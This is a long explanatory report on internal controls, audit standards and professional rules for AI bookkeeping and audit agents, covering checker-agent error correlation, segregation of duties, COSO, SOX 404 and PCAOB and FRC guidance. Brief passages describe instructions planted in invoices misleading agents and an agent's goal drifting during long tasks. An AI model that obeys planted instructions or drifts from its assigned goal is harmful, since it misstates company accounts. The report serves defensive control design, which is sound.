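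Choi and Xie's field data are the best evidence for escalating work to a human reviewer, but they support it mainly when the reviewer is experienced. This creates a future problem, because junior accountants have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that agents now take over. MIT Sloan lists as an open question how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

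### Seeded test errors

A firm can plant known errors among the entries and count how many the reviewer finds. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds nine real ones, the best estimate is that there were 15 real errors and six remain. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so there could plausibly be between 11 and 25 real errors. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but the errors that are easy to plant, such as duplicated invoices, can also be fairly easy to spot, and others, such as misread leases, are hard to plant and hard to spot.

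Planting errors might also help reviewers stay vigilant. Adding 20 false entries to 500 with five real errors raises the share of wrong entries from one in 100 to about one in 21, so the reviewer has more reason to expect an error. This is a plausible remedy for the problem that Bastani and Cachon describe, but no trial of it in accounting was found. A firm that tries it should plant the errors in a copy of the entries, because a planted error left in the ledger would be a real misstatement.

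### Independent recalculation

In this method, someone works out the answer from the documents before seeing the agent's. It has the most direct experimental support of the four methods, though none of that support comes from accounting. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people rely too heavily on an AI system less often when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* draws on the same idea but doesn't assume that it will work equally well for accountants. It warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to their own first mistake.

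Doing this for every entry would cancel the saving, so it makes most sense for a few large items that need judgement, such as an accrual for unbilled legal work. Ordinary software can redo sums and depreciation schedules at almost no cost, but it will repeat the agent's error if it starts from the agent's inputs. A second AI model is cheaper than an accountant, but different models made the same mistakes in the tests of month-end work.

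When a manager reviews an agent's accrual, the order of the steps matters more than who does the arithmetic. A manager who opens the agent's workpaper first may end up checking only whether the agent's figure seems reasonable. Estimating the accrual from the contract and the timesheets beforehand, and writing the figure down, gives the manager something to compare with the agent's figure.

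## How can segregation of duties and other controls be applied to AI agents?

Segregation of duties means that different parties approve a transaction, record it, hold the assets and check the records, so that one party can catch another's mistake or theft. This builds independent checks into the whole process, much as a manager makes a single check independent by estimating an accrual before seeing the agent's figure.

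### The four duties

When the design studio bought its catalogues, a manager approved the bill and the bookkeeper recorded it. Whoever could send money from the bank account had custody of the studio's cash, and whoever compared the ledger with the bank statement did the checking. If one party holds two of these duties, some frauds and errors become much easier:

| Duties held by one party | Fraud this allows | Error this lets through |
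|---|---|---|
| Approving and paying | Paying a company that the approver secretly owns | An overcharge that nobody else looks at |
| Recording and holding cash | Keeping a customer's $500 and writing off the debt | Recording an invoice twice and paying it twice |
| Holding cash and checking | Stealing $500 and listing it as a deposit the bank hasn't processed | A payment to the wrong supplier |
| Recording and checking | Disguising a private purchase as printing costs | Misreading a contract the same way both times |

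Two people can still get around segregation of duties by stealing together, but the first has to ask the second, who may refuse or tell the owner. Much of the protection comes from that risk. The risk is smaller when the second party is an AI agent, because a thief may be able to change the agent's settings instead of persuading it.

### When two agents count as one party

If one agent prepares entries and another checks them using the same login, the accounting system treats them as a single user with the rights of both. The log can't show which agent posted an entry, and an attacker who gains control of either can use all those rights. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, warns that giving one agent access to email, purchasing, the ledger and payments can put decades of financial controls under a single identity.

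Separate logins for the preparer and checker agents help much less if the same employee administers both. That employee could single-handedly commit a fraud that used to need two people, by telling the preparer to record invoices from a fake supplier and the checker to ignore that supplier.

A checking agent can also miss an error because it follows the same instructions as the preparing agent. If a company's accounting guide wrongly says to record the full price of an annual subscription as a cost when the company pays it, the preparer will follow the guide and the checker will confirm that it did. Two agents that run on the same model may misread the same lease clause, and a sentence planted in an invoice may mislead both agents if both read it.

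Whether two agents count as separate therefore depends on which risk the company is worried about. Separate logins and administrators matter most for fraud, and different models, instructions and source documents matter most for honest mistakes. Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee separation either, because reviewers readily accept an answer that is already in front of them.

### What a shared blind spot does to the error rate

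Suppose the preparer gets 2% of entries wrong and the checker misses 10% of those errors. If the two agents' mistakes are independent, 0.2% of entries are still wrong after checking. In a month with 500 entries, the preparer makes ten errors and the checker misses one.

Now suppose the checker shares half of the preparer's blind spots. Five of the ten errors come from misunderstandings that both agents have, so the checker passes all five. It misses 10% of the other five, or half an error on average. That leaves 5.5 errors, or 1.1% of entries. If *e* is the preparer's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that fall in a common blind spot, and *m* is the share of the remaining errors that the checker misses, the share of entries still wrong is

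*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

| Errors in a common blind spot | Entries still wrong | Errors left in 500 entries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.38% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.65% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.10% | 5.5 |
| All | 2.00% | 10.0 |

A more careful checker hardly helps. If it missed only 1% of the errors outside the common blind spot, 1.01% of entries would still be wrong. Cutting the overlap from 50% to 25% would reduce errors much more, even with the original checker.

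A company could easily overestimate how many errors its checker catches. If it tests the checker by planting errors unrelated to the preparer's blind spots, the checker will catch 90% of them, even though it catches only 45% of the preparer's own errors. A better test would use real errors by the preparer that accountants, suppliers or auditors later found.

Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for bookkeeping agents. The closest evidence comes from language models that grade other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten such graders and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent graders, which matches the usual formula, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would provide less information than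 five independent ones.

Choosing a checker from another developer should reduce the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But the correlation was also higher among more accurate models, so a company that picks the two best models may get two that make similar mistakes. Using a different type of AI doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made nearly all of the errors that one specialised grading model made confidently. One possible reason is that the graders didn't know about unwritten conventions, which is also a common problem in bookkeeping.

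A checker that looks for contradictions will still miss shared errors that are internally consistent, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. An outside document, such as a supplier's statement, is more useful than a third opinion from a model.

### Paying a supplier, step by step

Suppose a company that handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month orders the same 1,200 catalogues for $2,400. It could divide the work between two agents, ordinary software and its staff:

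1. The intake agent, the recording agent and the payment software each have their own login and a named employee who answers for them. Nobody who approves or releases payments can change the agents' settings.
2. The intake agent can read the invoice mailbox and fill in a form with the supplier, invoice number, quantity and amount. It can't open the ledger or the bank's system, and neither agent can edit the list of suppliers' bank accounts.
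3. The recording agent drafts the journal entry, but it has no right to post it.
4. A rules engine matches the invoice to the purchase order and the warehouse's receipt. It holds the invoice if the quantity or amount is more than 2% too high or if the invoice number has appeared before.
5. A manager approves the invoice, which posts the entry. One manager can approve up to $5,000, and larger amounts need two.
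6. The payment software takes the bank details from the approved list. A finance employee who had no part in the earlier steps releases the payment in the bank's own system.
7. A separate system logs every step. The agents can add to the log but can't edit or delete anything in it.
8. If the entry turns out to be wrong, an accountant posts an equal and opposite entry and leaves the original in place. If the payment was wrong, the accountant also contacts the bank.

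Each of these controls leaves a gap:

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | One agent recording an invoice and paying it | An administrator who controls both agents |
| Least access | A planted instruction to make a transfer | A wrong amount entered in the form |
| Drafts only | An agent posting a mistake by itself | A manager who approves 200 drafts with one click |
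| Match by fixed rules | Overcharges, duplicates and bills for goods that never arrived | A fake order with a fake receipt, or a cost in the wrong month |
| Approval limits | A single large payment that nobody authorised | A large bill split into several small ones |
| Human release | A payment that looks out of place | A payment that looks normal |
| Protected log | An agent erasing its tracks | Everything, until somebody reads it |
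| Reversal | A lasting error in the ledger | Money that has gone, and decisions based on the wrong figures |

The company should use ordinary software for the fourth step because, as the malha test showed, fixed rules catch duplicates and similar defects more reliably than agents do. But a supplier can exploit a rule's tolerance. A printer who works out that the limit is 2%, for example, could add $48 to every $2,400 invoice, or $4,800 over 100 invoices. The software can catch this by adding up the differences for each supplier. It can't match an invoice for legal advice to a warehouse receipt, so someone who received the advice has to confirm that it was provided.

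Approval limits have a similar weakness. Someone could get a $20,000 bill past a single manager by splitting it into five invoices of $4,000, unless the software also limits the monthly total for each supplier. Journal entries are easy to reverse, but bank transfers are hard to reverse because the recipient may have moved the money before anyone complains. Holding the first payment to any new bank account for two days would cost little and give staff time to call the supplier.

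### A framework for internal control

Many companies organise their controls with a framework from COSO, a committee of five American accounting, auditing and finance bodies. The framework dates from 2013 and has five components and 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies it to generative AI, including agents that carry out tasks with many steps:

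- The control environment determines who is responsible. Each AI tool needs a named owner with the authority to change it.
- Risk assessment covers what could go wrong, and whether simpler software would do the job more reliably.
- Control activities are the checks themselves, such as matching an invoice to its order.
- Information and communication includes keeping the prompts, inputs, outputs, sources and model version behind each result.
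- Monitoring means finding out whether the controls still work after the data, the prompts or the model change.

COSO advises companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. It also advises them to separate the power to configure the system from the authority to approve its output, so that one administrator doesn't control both. In one example, a reconciliation agent posts an entry automatically only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Any change to the threshold needs approval from several people, followed by a check of sample entries. Otherwise, a busy team might lower the threshold a little every month to clear its backlog.

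In another example, an accounting team used AI to accrue costs based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system stopped recording the monthly cost. The team found the omission when it compared the month's figures with what it expected, but the close took longer and the next month needed an adjustment. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller, who is in charge of the accounts, review the accrual logic at every close.

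COSO suggests metrics, such as the share of automatic entries that staff later reverse, but leaves companies to decide what level is acceptable. It also recommends comparing results across independent AI models, but the research on correlated errors suggests that few models are independent enough for their agreement to be strong evidence.

### What section 404 asks of management

Companies listed in the US must by law assess these controls. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires a company's annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting, and to include management's assessment of whether that control was effective at the end of the financial year. The company's external auditor must give its own opinion on the assessment, but smaller and newly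 listed companies are exempt from this requirement.

Many more companies may soon be exempt from needing an auditor's opinion on their internal control. *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, describes a May 2026 proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Only companies whose publicly held shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row would still need the opinion. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that about 81% of the US companies the SEC analysed could go without it. Their managers would still have to assess internal control themselves, but no outsider would have to test whether their conclusions about their AI agents are right.

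*SEC's Guidance to Management on Evaluating Internal Control* (Posner, 2007) explains that the SEC asks for controls that give reasonable assurance, which it says is not an "absolute standard of exactitude". Management must report a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. An agent that gets 2% of small invoices wrong might be acceptable if later checks would catch any large error, but an error rate of 0.1% might be too high for an agent that handles the largest sales contracts with nobody checking its work.

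The SEC has no special rules for AI in financial reporting. Michal Dusza, an SEC deputy chief accountant, said in June 2026 that the technology was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He pointed companies to existing frameworks such as COSO's and asked whether managers know which of their outside service providers use AI.

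How much evidence a company needs about an agent depends on how it uses the agent. COSO says a company relies on AI when the output is part of the evidence that a control works. If an agent matches entries to documents and a manager approves them after seeing only the agent's output, the company relies on the agent. It then has to record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and keep enough evidence for an auditor. If an employee redoes all the matches, or a sample of them, the company doesn't rely on the agent in this sense and needs less evidence about it. *AI for ICFR*, by the accounting firm Crowe, makes the same distinction between AI as a productivity aid and AI as part of a control.

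In the payment process above, the agents only read invoices and draft entries. The controls are the fixed rules, the approvals and the release of the payment, which companies already know how to test.

### Testing a control that can give different answers

Testing a fixed rule is fairly simple. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, describes how to test an invoice match by checking the tolerance settings, then simulating one transaction that should pass and one that should trigger the limit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing internal control, an auditor may rely on the same automated control in later years without repeating the test, after verifying that the control hasn't changed and that the company has effective controls over its software. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking and allows it because human failure generally doesn't affect fully automated controls.

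A language model is a poor candidate for benchmarking. The PCAOB says the method suits stable programs, including purchased software that the customer can't modify. A company can't modify a model that it uses over the internet either, but the model's developer can. Even if nothing changes, the model may give a wrong answer to a question it previously answered correctly.

The company therefore has to estimate an error rate. Suppose it wants an agent to spot invoices that don't match their contracts. It collects 60 past invoices with known mismatches and runs the agent five times on each. The agent catches 57 of the mismatches in every run, catches two in three runs out of five, and never catches the last. Its overall score is 97%. A second run could catch the two mismatches it sometimes misses, but the last needs a fixed rule or a person to catch it.

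The 300 runs show how much the agent's answers vary, but they cover only 60 faults, so they provide little evidence about other types of fault. The company should also include correct invoices to count false alarms.

COSO expects companies to replace simple pass-or-fail tests with tolerances on several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage. Tolerances make sense for random errors if one of them is set in money, because missing 1% of faults matters far more on $500,000 invoices than on $50 ones. They are less suitable for instructions planted by an attacker, who can keep trying until one works.

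When the model changes, the company has to repeat the test, and COSO wants this done before the change affects operations. Suppose the old version catches 190 of 200 known faults and the new one catches 194. The new version could have caught nine faults that the old one missed but missed five that the old one caught. If those five are all in foreign-currency invoices, a company with many suppliers abroad might be worse off with the new version. The company should compare the two versions fault by fault and have a person check foreign-currency invoices until it has fixed the problem.

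Management's assessment under section 404 applies to the last day of the financial year. If a company switches models in November, its tests from June cover a system that it no longer uses on 31 December. Some companies may want to freeze their models for the last quarter, but they would miss improvements, and the developer may withdraw the old version anyway.

Regular monitoring can catch unannounced changes if it is frequent enough. In another of COSO's examples, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. A quarterly check showed that a supplier's update to the text recognition had worsened the results, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But the fault could have gone unnoticed for up to three months between checks.

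### Do the controls cancel the savings?

One objection to these controls is that they cost as much as the agent saves. *Get governance right before scaling AI* (Davison, 2026) presents finance chiefs' decision as one between immediate returns and putting governance first. If an employee takes six minutes to process an invoice, 1,000 invoices a month take 100 hours, and having someone redo them all after the agent would cancel the saving.

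But the company can match the amount of checking to what an error would cost. The numbers below are assumptions:

| Invoices | Number | Average amount | Human work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500, known supplier, clean match | 700 | $200 | Trace a random 5%, five minutes each | 2.9 |
| $500 to $10,000, known supplier, clean match | 250 | $2,000 | Review each for two minutes | 8.3 |
| Over $10,000, failed match or new bank details | 50 | $30,000 | Redo each in ten minutes | 8.3 |

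This takes about 20 hours. If testing the agents, reading the logs and managing their settings take another 15, the company still saves 65 hours a month. The 50 invoices that a person redoes account for 70% of the money.

The company would accept more risk on small invoices by posting and paying them without individual approval. If 2% of them went completely wrong, it would lose about $2,800 a month. Tracing the other 665 would take 55 hours and cost about $3,300 at $60 an hour, more than the errors it could prevent. A dishonest supplier might deliberately keep invoices under $500, but a monthly limit for each supplier would restrict the loss.

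Amount alone is a poor guide because some errors are much easier to undo than others. An accountant can correct $50,000 of printing costs recorded as rent at any time before the accounts are issued, but may never recover $400 sent to a stranger's account. An invoice with new bank details therefore belongs in the third row, whatever its amount.

The work left to people is different from ordinary bookkeeping. Umesh reports from ACCA's research that their effort shifts to setting the limits, dealing with exceptions and making the final judgement.

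Small businesses gain less from a design like this, because the 15 hours of upkeep don't shrink much with the number of invoices. A studio with 60 invoices a month spends only six hours on them. It would do better to use the approval settings in its accounting package and its bank's system. But an agent could help such a studio separate duties. If one bookkeeper used to record the bills, pay them and reconcile the bank account, the agent could draft the entries, the owner could release the payments and an outside accountant could reconcile the account. The bookkeeper should not then administer the agent.

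## What do professional standards require of those who use agents?

A company can decide how closely to check the small invoices an agent records. Auditors and tax advisers have less freedom, because regulators and professional bodies set minimum standards for their work. An accountant who breaks a binding standard can face a fine, a ban or expulsion from a professional body. Guidance suggests how to meet those standards, and ignoring it isn't an offence in itself. Almost everything standard-setters have written specifically about agents is guidance. The binding standards are mostly older, and they cover agents because they cover any tool an accountant uses.

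Many countries adopt the auditing standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and the code of ethics that the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes for all professional accountants. In the United States, the PCAOB sets the standards for audits of listed companies and the AICPA sets them for most private ones.

| Who uses the agent | Binding standards | Guidance |
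|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a UK company | UK versions of the international auditing standards | FRC, March 2026 |
| Auditor of a US listed company | PCAOB standards | PCAOB staff guidance, in preparation |
| Auditor of a US private company | AICPA auditing standards | AICPA practice aid, October 2026 |
| Auditor in many other countries | International auditing standards | IAASB guides, from November 2026 |
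| Accountant in business | The ethics code of their professional body, if they belong to one | COSO on internal control |
| US tax adviser | Treasury Circular 230, and the AICPA's tax standards for its members | The AICPA's explanations of its tax standards |

### The FRC's guidance for UK auditors

The most detailed guidance on agents comes from the FRC, which published it on 30 March 2026 for the central teams that build AI tools at audit firms. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC calls the guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator. It describes the guidance as a record of good practice, not a response to poor audits, and stresses that the human auditor is still accountable.

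The FRC divides the risks to an audit into three kinds. The first two examples below are its own, and the third is hypothetical.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Deficient output: the tool's answer is wrong or incomplete | A tool evaluates each of a client's controls separately. Nobody asked it to look for weaknesses that the controls share, so it rates the whole system too highly |
| Misuse of output: the answer is right, but the auditor uses it wrongly | A tool summarises the leases in a set of contracts. The auditor takes this for a summary of everything in them and never looks for other obligations |
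| Non-compliant methodology: the firm's approved method doesn't meet auditing standards | A firm lets a quick AI check of every invoice replace all its stronger tests of individual invoices |

A better model would help when the output is deficient, but not when the auditor misunderstands a correct answer or the firm has approved a weak method.

Agents can produce deficient output in ways that a single answer from a chatbot can't. The FRC warns that an agent's understanding of its goal may drift during a long task, because the agent repeatedly compresses its instructions to fit its limited memory. After several rounds of compression, an agent told to find invoices that were unpaid at the year-end might look for any unpaid invoice. A small error in one step can also grow as later steps build on it.

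The guidance groups the remedies for deficient output into four kinds:

- System design includes splitting a task into smaller steps, leaving calculations to ordinary software, and setting limits on what the agent can do without permission.
- Certification means evaluating and testing the tool before auditors rely on it.
- Staff education and governance cover training, and rules about who can use the tool, for what and with which prompts.
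- Human review and oversight include checking the final output and, for agents, approving certain actions along the way.

Firms can rely more on one safeguard and less on another. A lighter review may be enough if a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. The review should be more thorough if auditors write their own prompts, because the firm's central tests are then weaker evidence of how the tool will perform.

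In one of the FRC's examples, a hypothetical firm builds a tool that summarises a client's board minutes to help auditors spot risks. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the whole period, and then combines the results, with references to the passages. The firm tests it on minutes from clients of different sizes and industries. The auditor must still read all the minutes, so the tool may save little time, but it could help the auditor find a theme they would have missed. The full reading also lets the firm tolerate more errors in the summary than it otherwise could. The firm considered a more complex tool that might have made this reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

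### Certifying a tool for one use

The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. A tool certified for use on board minutes would need another certification before auditors used it to find leases. The results of FinancialAuditBench support this approach, because models did far better on some types of workpaper than on others, and a single certificate for "audit work" would hide those differences.

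The tests should include ordinary and unusual cases, a wide variety of clients, and cases designed around the model's known weaknesses. A firm usually can't inspect a model's training data or see how the model reaches an answer. The FRC doesn't rule out using such a model, but suggests that the firm may need to test it more. The firm may need to recertify the tool if the model changes, errors appear, or auditors want to use the tool for something else. During a trial, audit teams often also carry out the old procedure in full.

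The FRC doesn't expect a certified tool to be perfect. Auditors aim to reduce the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level. A firm may therefore accept more errors from a tool if using it makes the audit as a whole less risky than other procedures would.

An agent that recognises errors less reliably than an auditor can still be more likely to find one if it reads every contract instead of a sample. Suppose a client has recorded five of its 1,000 sales contracts wrongly. An auditor who tests 60 at random and recognises every error has a 27% chance of finding at least one. An agent that reads all 1,000 but recognises each error only 60% of the time has a 99% chance, if its mistakes are independent.

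The 99% figure depends on the agent's mistakes on different contracts being independent. If all five contracts contain the same unusual clause, the agent may misunderstand every one. If there is a one-in-three chance of this, the agent's chance of finding an error falls from 99% to 66%. That is still better than 27%, but a firm that believed the 99% figure would do too little other testing.

In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, criticises the FRC's guidance for giving automation bias just one paragraph. He also criticises it for not explaining how firms should work with vendors, who supply most of the AI tools in audit as features of existing products. The first criticism is a little unfair, because the guidance also mentions automation bias in its pages on review and oversight, where it suggests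 that reviewers form their own view of some items and compare it with the tool's output. But it doesn't tell them to form that view before they see the output, which is the part with the best experimental support.

Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, says the guidance pays too little attention to smaller firms. These firms don't have specialist teams to build and certify tools, and they depend heavily on outside suppliers. A five-partner firm could still test a vendor's agent on last year's audit files, where it already knows what its staff found.

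### Evidence in audits of US listed companies

The PCAOB has no standard written for AI agents, but its general standards on evidence, supervision and documentation bind auditors whatever tools they use. The PCAOB (2024) announced in August that the SEC had approved changes to clarify auditors' duties when they use software to analyse electronic data, known as technology-assisted analysis. GRC Report's *SEC Approves PCAOB's Audit Reforms* quotes Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, as saying that the changes reduce the risk of an auditor issuing an opinion without reliable evidence. The changes apply in full to audits of the 2026 calendar year, according to an article by the accountant Svetlana Gadzhieva for CalCPA, California's society of certified public accountants. They don't deal with AI specifically, or with how firms should govern their AI tools.

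Under AS 1105, the standard on evidence, auditors must evaluate whether the information they obtain or process with technology is relevant and reliable. An agent can compare 10,000 payments with a spreadsheet in minutes, but a match proves little if the client prepared the spreadsheet. Some agents in FinancialAuditBench relied on a client's report in this way. A client could also alter a bank statement before sending the file to the auditor, so the auditor has to test whether the client changed it or test the client's controls over such files.

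AS 2301 covers how auditors respond to risks. When auditors use technology-assisted analysis to test individual items, they must investigate the items it identifies and determine whether these point to misstatements or weak controls, individually or together. If an agent flags 239 entries in a ledger, the auditor must investigate them. False alarms therefore add work that the auditor must do, so firms have a reason to measure an agent's false alarm rate before they use it on a client.

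### Supervision and documentation

AS 1201 makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for supervising the team. How closely the partner must supervise depends on the risk of material misstatement and on each team member's knowledge and skill. The PCAOB wrote this standard for people, and an agent isn't a team member as the standard uses the term. The safest reading is that the agent's work counts as the work of whoever used it, and that the partner must supervise that person as if they had done the work by hand. A trainee who has an agent test revenue needs close supervision even if the workpaper looks like a senior auditor's, because revenue has a high risk of misstatement, agents often make mistakes in testing it, and the trainee may not notice them.

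Documentation practices are harder to adapt to agents. AS 1215 requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. A note that "the agent tested 60 invoices and found no exceptions" would not meet this standard. The prompt alone would not meet it either, since the same agent may give a different answer next time. An outsider would also need to know which version of the model ran, which documents it read, what it flagged and how the auditor dealt with each flag.

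Gadzhieva's article for CalCPA reports that PCAOB inspectors have already found failures of this kind, mostly in the testing of journal entries. Firms had used AI to detect unusual entries without documenting how they had calibrated it, what data it used or how they had evaluated false alarms. The article doesn't identify the inspection reports, so it isn't clear how many firms this involved. It also says that missing documentation is a deficiency even when the AI's output was correct. Without records, nobody can tell whether the procedure was reliable or produced the right result by chance.

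### QC 1000 and the PCAOB's agenda

Audit firms also have binding firm-wide duties. QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality control standard, requires firms to identify and respond to what could go wrong in their audits, including with the technology they use. The PCAOB has postponed the standard once, and a PCAOB notice confirms that the older interim standards remain in force until 15 December 2026. In September, the PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000 to reduce its costs but kept that date. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, so as of early December the standard was still due to take effect on 15 December.

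None of the amendments is about AI, but two of them could matter to firms that use agents. A firm that finds a problem in one audit has to check its other audits for similar problems only if the first problem left, or could have left, the auditor with too little evidence or the wrong overall conclusion. This is reasonable when one employee makes a mistake, but if 200 audit teams use the same agent, they may all have the same problem. The firm might find an error at a client where it is harmless and never check its other clients, where the same error could be serious.

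The other amendment lets a firm consider all its safeguards against a risk when deciding whether it has a quality control deficiency. If an agent misses some errors, the firm can cite the manager's review of the agent's work as a safeguard. The firm should first find out how many of the agent's errors the manager catches.

The PCAOB is also considering whether its standards need to change. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) reported in May that the board planned to research how it might need to respond to the growing use of technology by auditors and companies. On 1 October, Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) reported that the board had updated its agenda after its first public consultation of this kind. The agenda includes the research project, now called Data and Technology, which could lead to a new standard, guidance or more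 research.

The PCAOB plans to issue staff guidance sooner, but gives no date. The guidance will cover how a company's use of "super intelligence" affects its audit, and how auditors can use it themselves. The term appears to be the board's current name for AI in general. A separate project on fraud may consider how technology changes auditors' duties to look for deliberate misstatements. No project on the agenda is a binding standard specifically for AI.

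### The AICPA's practice aid

Auditors of most US private companies follow the AICPA's auditing standards. Gadzhieva explains for CalCPA what these standards already imply for the use of agents. Neither an AI-generated list of exceptions nor a dashboard that shows every test in green is sufficient evidence by itself. Auditors must check that the client's data are accurate and complete before an AI tool analyses them. They also need to know whether the tool follows fixed logic or produces probable answers. They must check a vendor's security before giving it client data, because the AICPA's code of conduct protects client confidentiality.

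In October 2025, the AICPA added questions and answers about technology in audits. RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) describes them as non-authoritative guidance on matters such as when standards permit automated tools and how auditors can analyse whole populations. Ho's *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits* explains that they build on auditors' existing duty to understand a client's computer systems, risks and controls.

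The AICPA followed this in October 2026 with a practice aid specifically about AI, which is also guidance. Its first part, described in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), covers AI at the company under audit. Auditors should find out early how much the company relies on AI, both in its accounting and in other departments that affect the accounts. For example, a customer service agent that promises refunds by email can create debts that the accounting department doesn't know about. Auditors should also distinguish AI from ordinary automation, since the two carry different risks, and consider whether the audit team needs a specialist.

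The second part covers the auditor's own tools. The engagement partner should understand them, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly. This is more specific than a general duty to supervise, but the requirement to understand the tools could become a formality if attending a vendor's demonstration is enough to meet it. A partner should at least know what the tool tends to miss.

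The AICPA has not yet added detailed guidance on two of the hardest questions about a client's AI: how to assess the risk of material misstatement and how to evaluate the evidence. Its Auditing Standards Board is considering whether generative and agentic AI need further guidance, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

### International auditing standards

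Outside the US, many auditors follow ISQM 1 and ISA 220, two binding IAASB standards on quality. ISQM 1 requires the firm to set quality objectives, identify the risks to them and respond to those risks. One objective is to have suitable technology and use it properly. ISA 220 gives the engagement partner overall responsibility for the quality of each audit. The partner has to make sure that the team has appropriate resources, including technology, and that somebody directs, supervises and reviews the work. If a firm buys an agent that can't read handwritten delivery notes, ISQM 1 requires the firm to deal with that risk in general, and ISA 220 requires the partner on each audit to consider whether the client has any handwritten notes.

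The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* explains how to apply the two standards to AI tools. The guides are not binding and introduce no new requirements. The first, published on 11 November 2026, covers what an AI tool is, its life cycle, who is responsible for what, and how to assess the risks. A guide to what firms should do before they deploy a tool is due in January or February 2027, and one on using and overseeing tools in an audit is due in April or May. The last, on monitoring tools and correcting problems, is due in July or August. Many firms will therefore have used agents for a full annual audit cycle before the series is complete.

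### Accountants in business

The main professional rules for an accountant who closes a company's books are in the ethics code of the accountant's professional body. Many bodies, including ACCA, base their codes on the IESBA code, while the AICPA has its own code for American accountants. Accountants doing this work have no duty to follow auditing standards. Many bookkeepers don't belong to a professional body, so only the law and their employer's policies apply to them.

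The IESBA revised its code in 2023 to deal with technology, and the changes took effect in December 2024. The code requires accountants to maintain their professional competence, which includes keeping up with relevant technology. It also forbids them to let undue reliance on technology compromise their judgement. An accountant who plans to use a tool's output must determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. The code lists factors to consider, such as:

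- what the tool does and how far the accountant will rely on it;
- whether the accountant, or an expert they can consult, understands the tool well enough to explain it;
- whether anyone has tested the tool for this purpose;
- whether the data going into it are suitable;
- what controls the employer has over access, use and updates.

An accountant must determine whether the use is appropriate, and the factors are only an aid in doing so. Suppose a finance director lets an agent close the month because it scored 91% on DualEntry's test. That score is weak evidence that the agent can find an unrecorded cost in a company's files, because the test's tasks are short. The director would have better grounds for relying on the agent after running it on three earlier months and comparing its entries with the corrected books.

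The code also limits what audit firms can sell to the clients they audit. Licensing a bookkeeping agent to such a client can count as a bookkeeping service under the code, and the firm could end up auditing its own tool's work. The code bans bookkeeping services to audit clients that are listed companies. For other audit clients, it permits these services only if they are routine or mechanical and the firm guards against the threat to its independence. A service isn't routine just because it is automated. For example, an agent makes a judgement when it decides whether legal fees are a cost or an advance to a client.

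### Tax preparers

Two sets of binding rules apply to many professional tax advisers in the US. One is the AICPA's tax standards, which bind its members. Since 2024 these standards have included a section on reliance on tools, which covers agents although it doesn't name them. Members may rely on tools such as tax software, but they must use professional judgement and care in doing so, and they remain responsible for the work.

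Treasury Circular 230 applies to certified public accountants, lawyers and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. They must exercise due diligence when they prepare, approve and file returns. They may generally rely in good faith on what a client tells them, but they must make reasonable inquiries if the information appears incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete.

For example, the return for the couple whose agent mislabelled the freelance fees would show daycare costs but earnings for only one spouse. An accountant should notice that this is odd and ask what the other spouse does. The duty to inquire still applies if the accountant never looks at the facts behind the return because the agent has already checked it.

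Circular 230 also presumes that advisers were diligent if they relied on another person's work and took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. An agent isn't a person, so an adviser who relies on one probably can't count on this protection. The adviser could argue that the vendor counts as a person, since the law often treats companies as persons, but few advisers supervise or train their software suppliers. It would still be sensible to treat an agent much like a new employee and check all the early returns it prepares.

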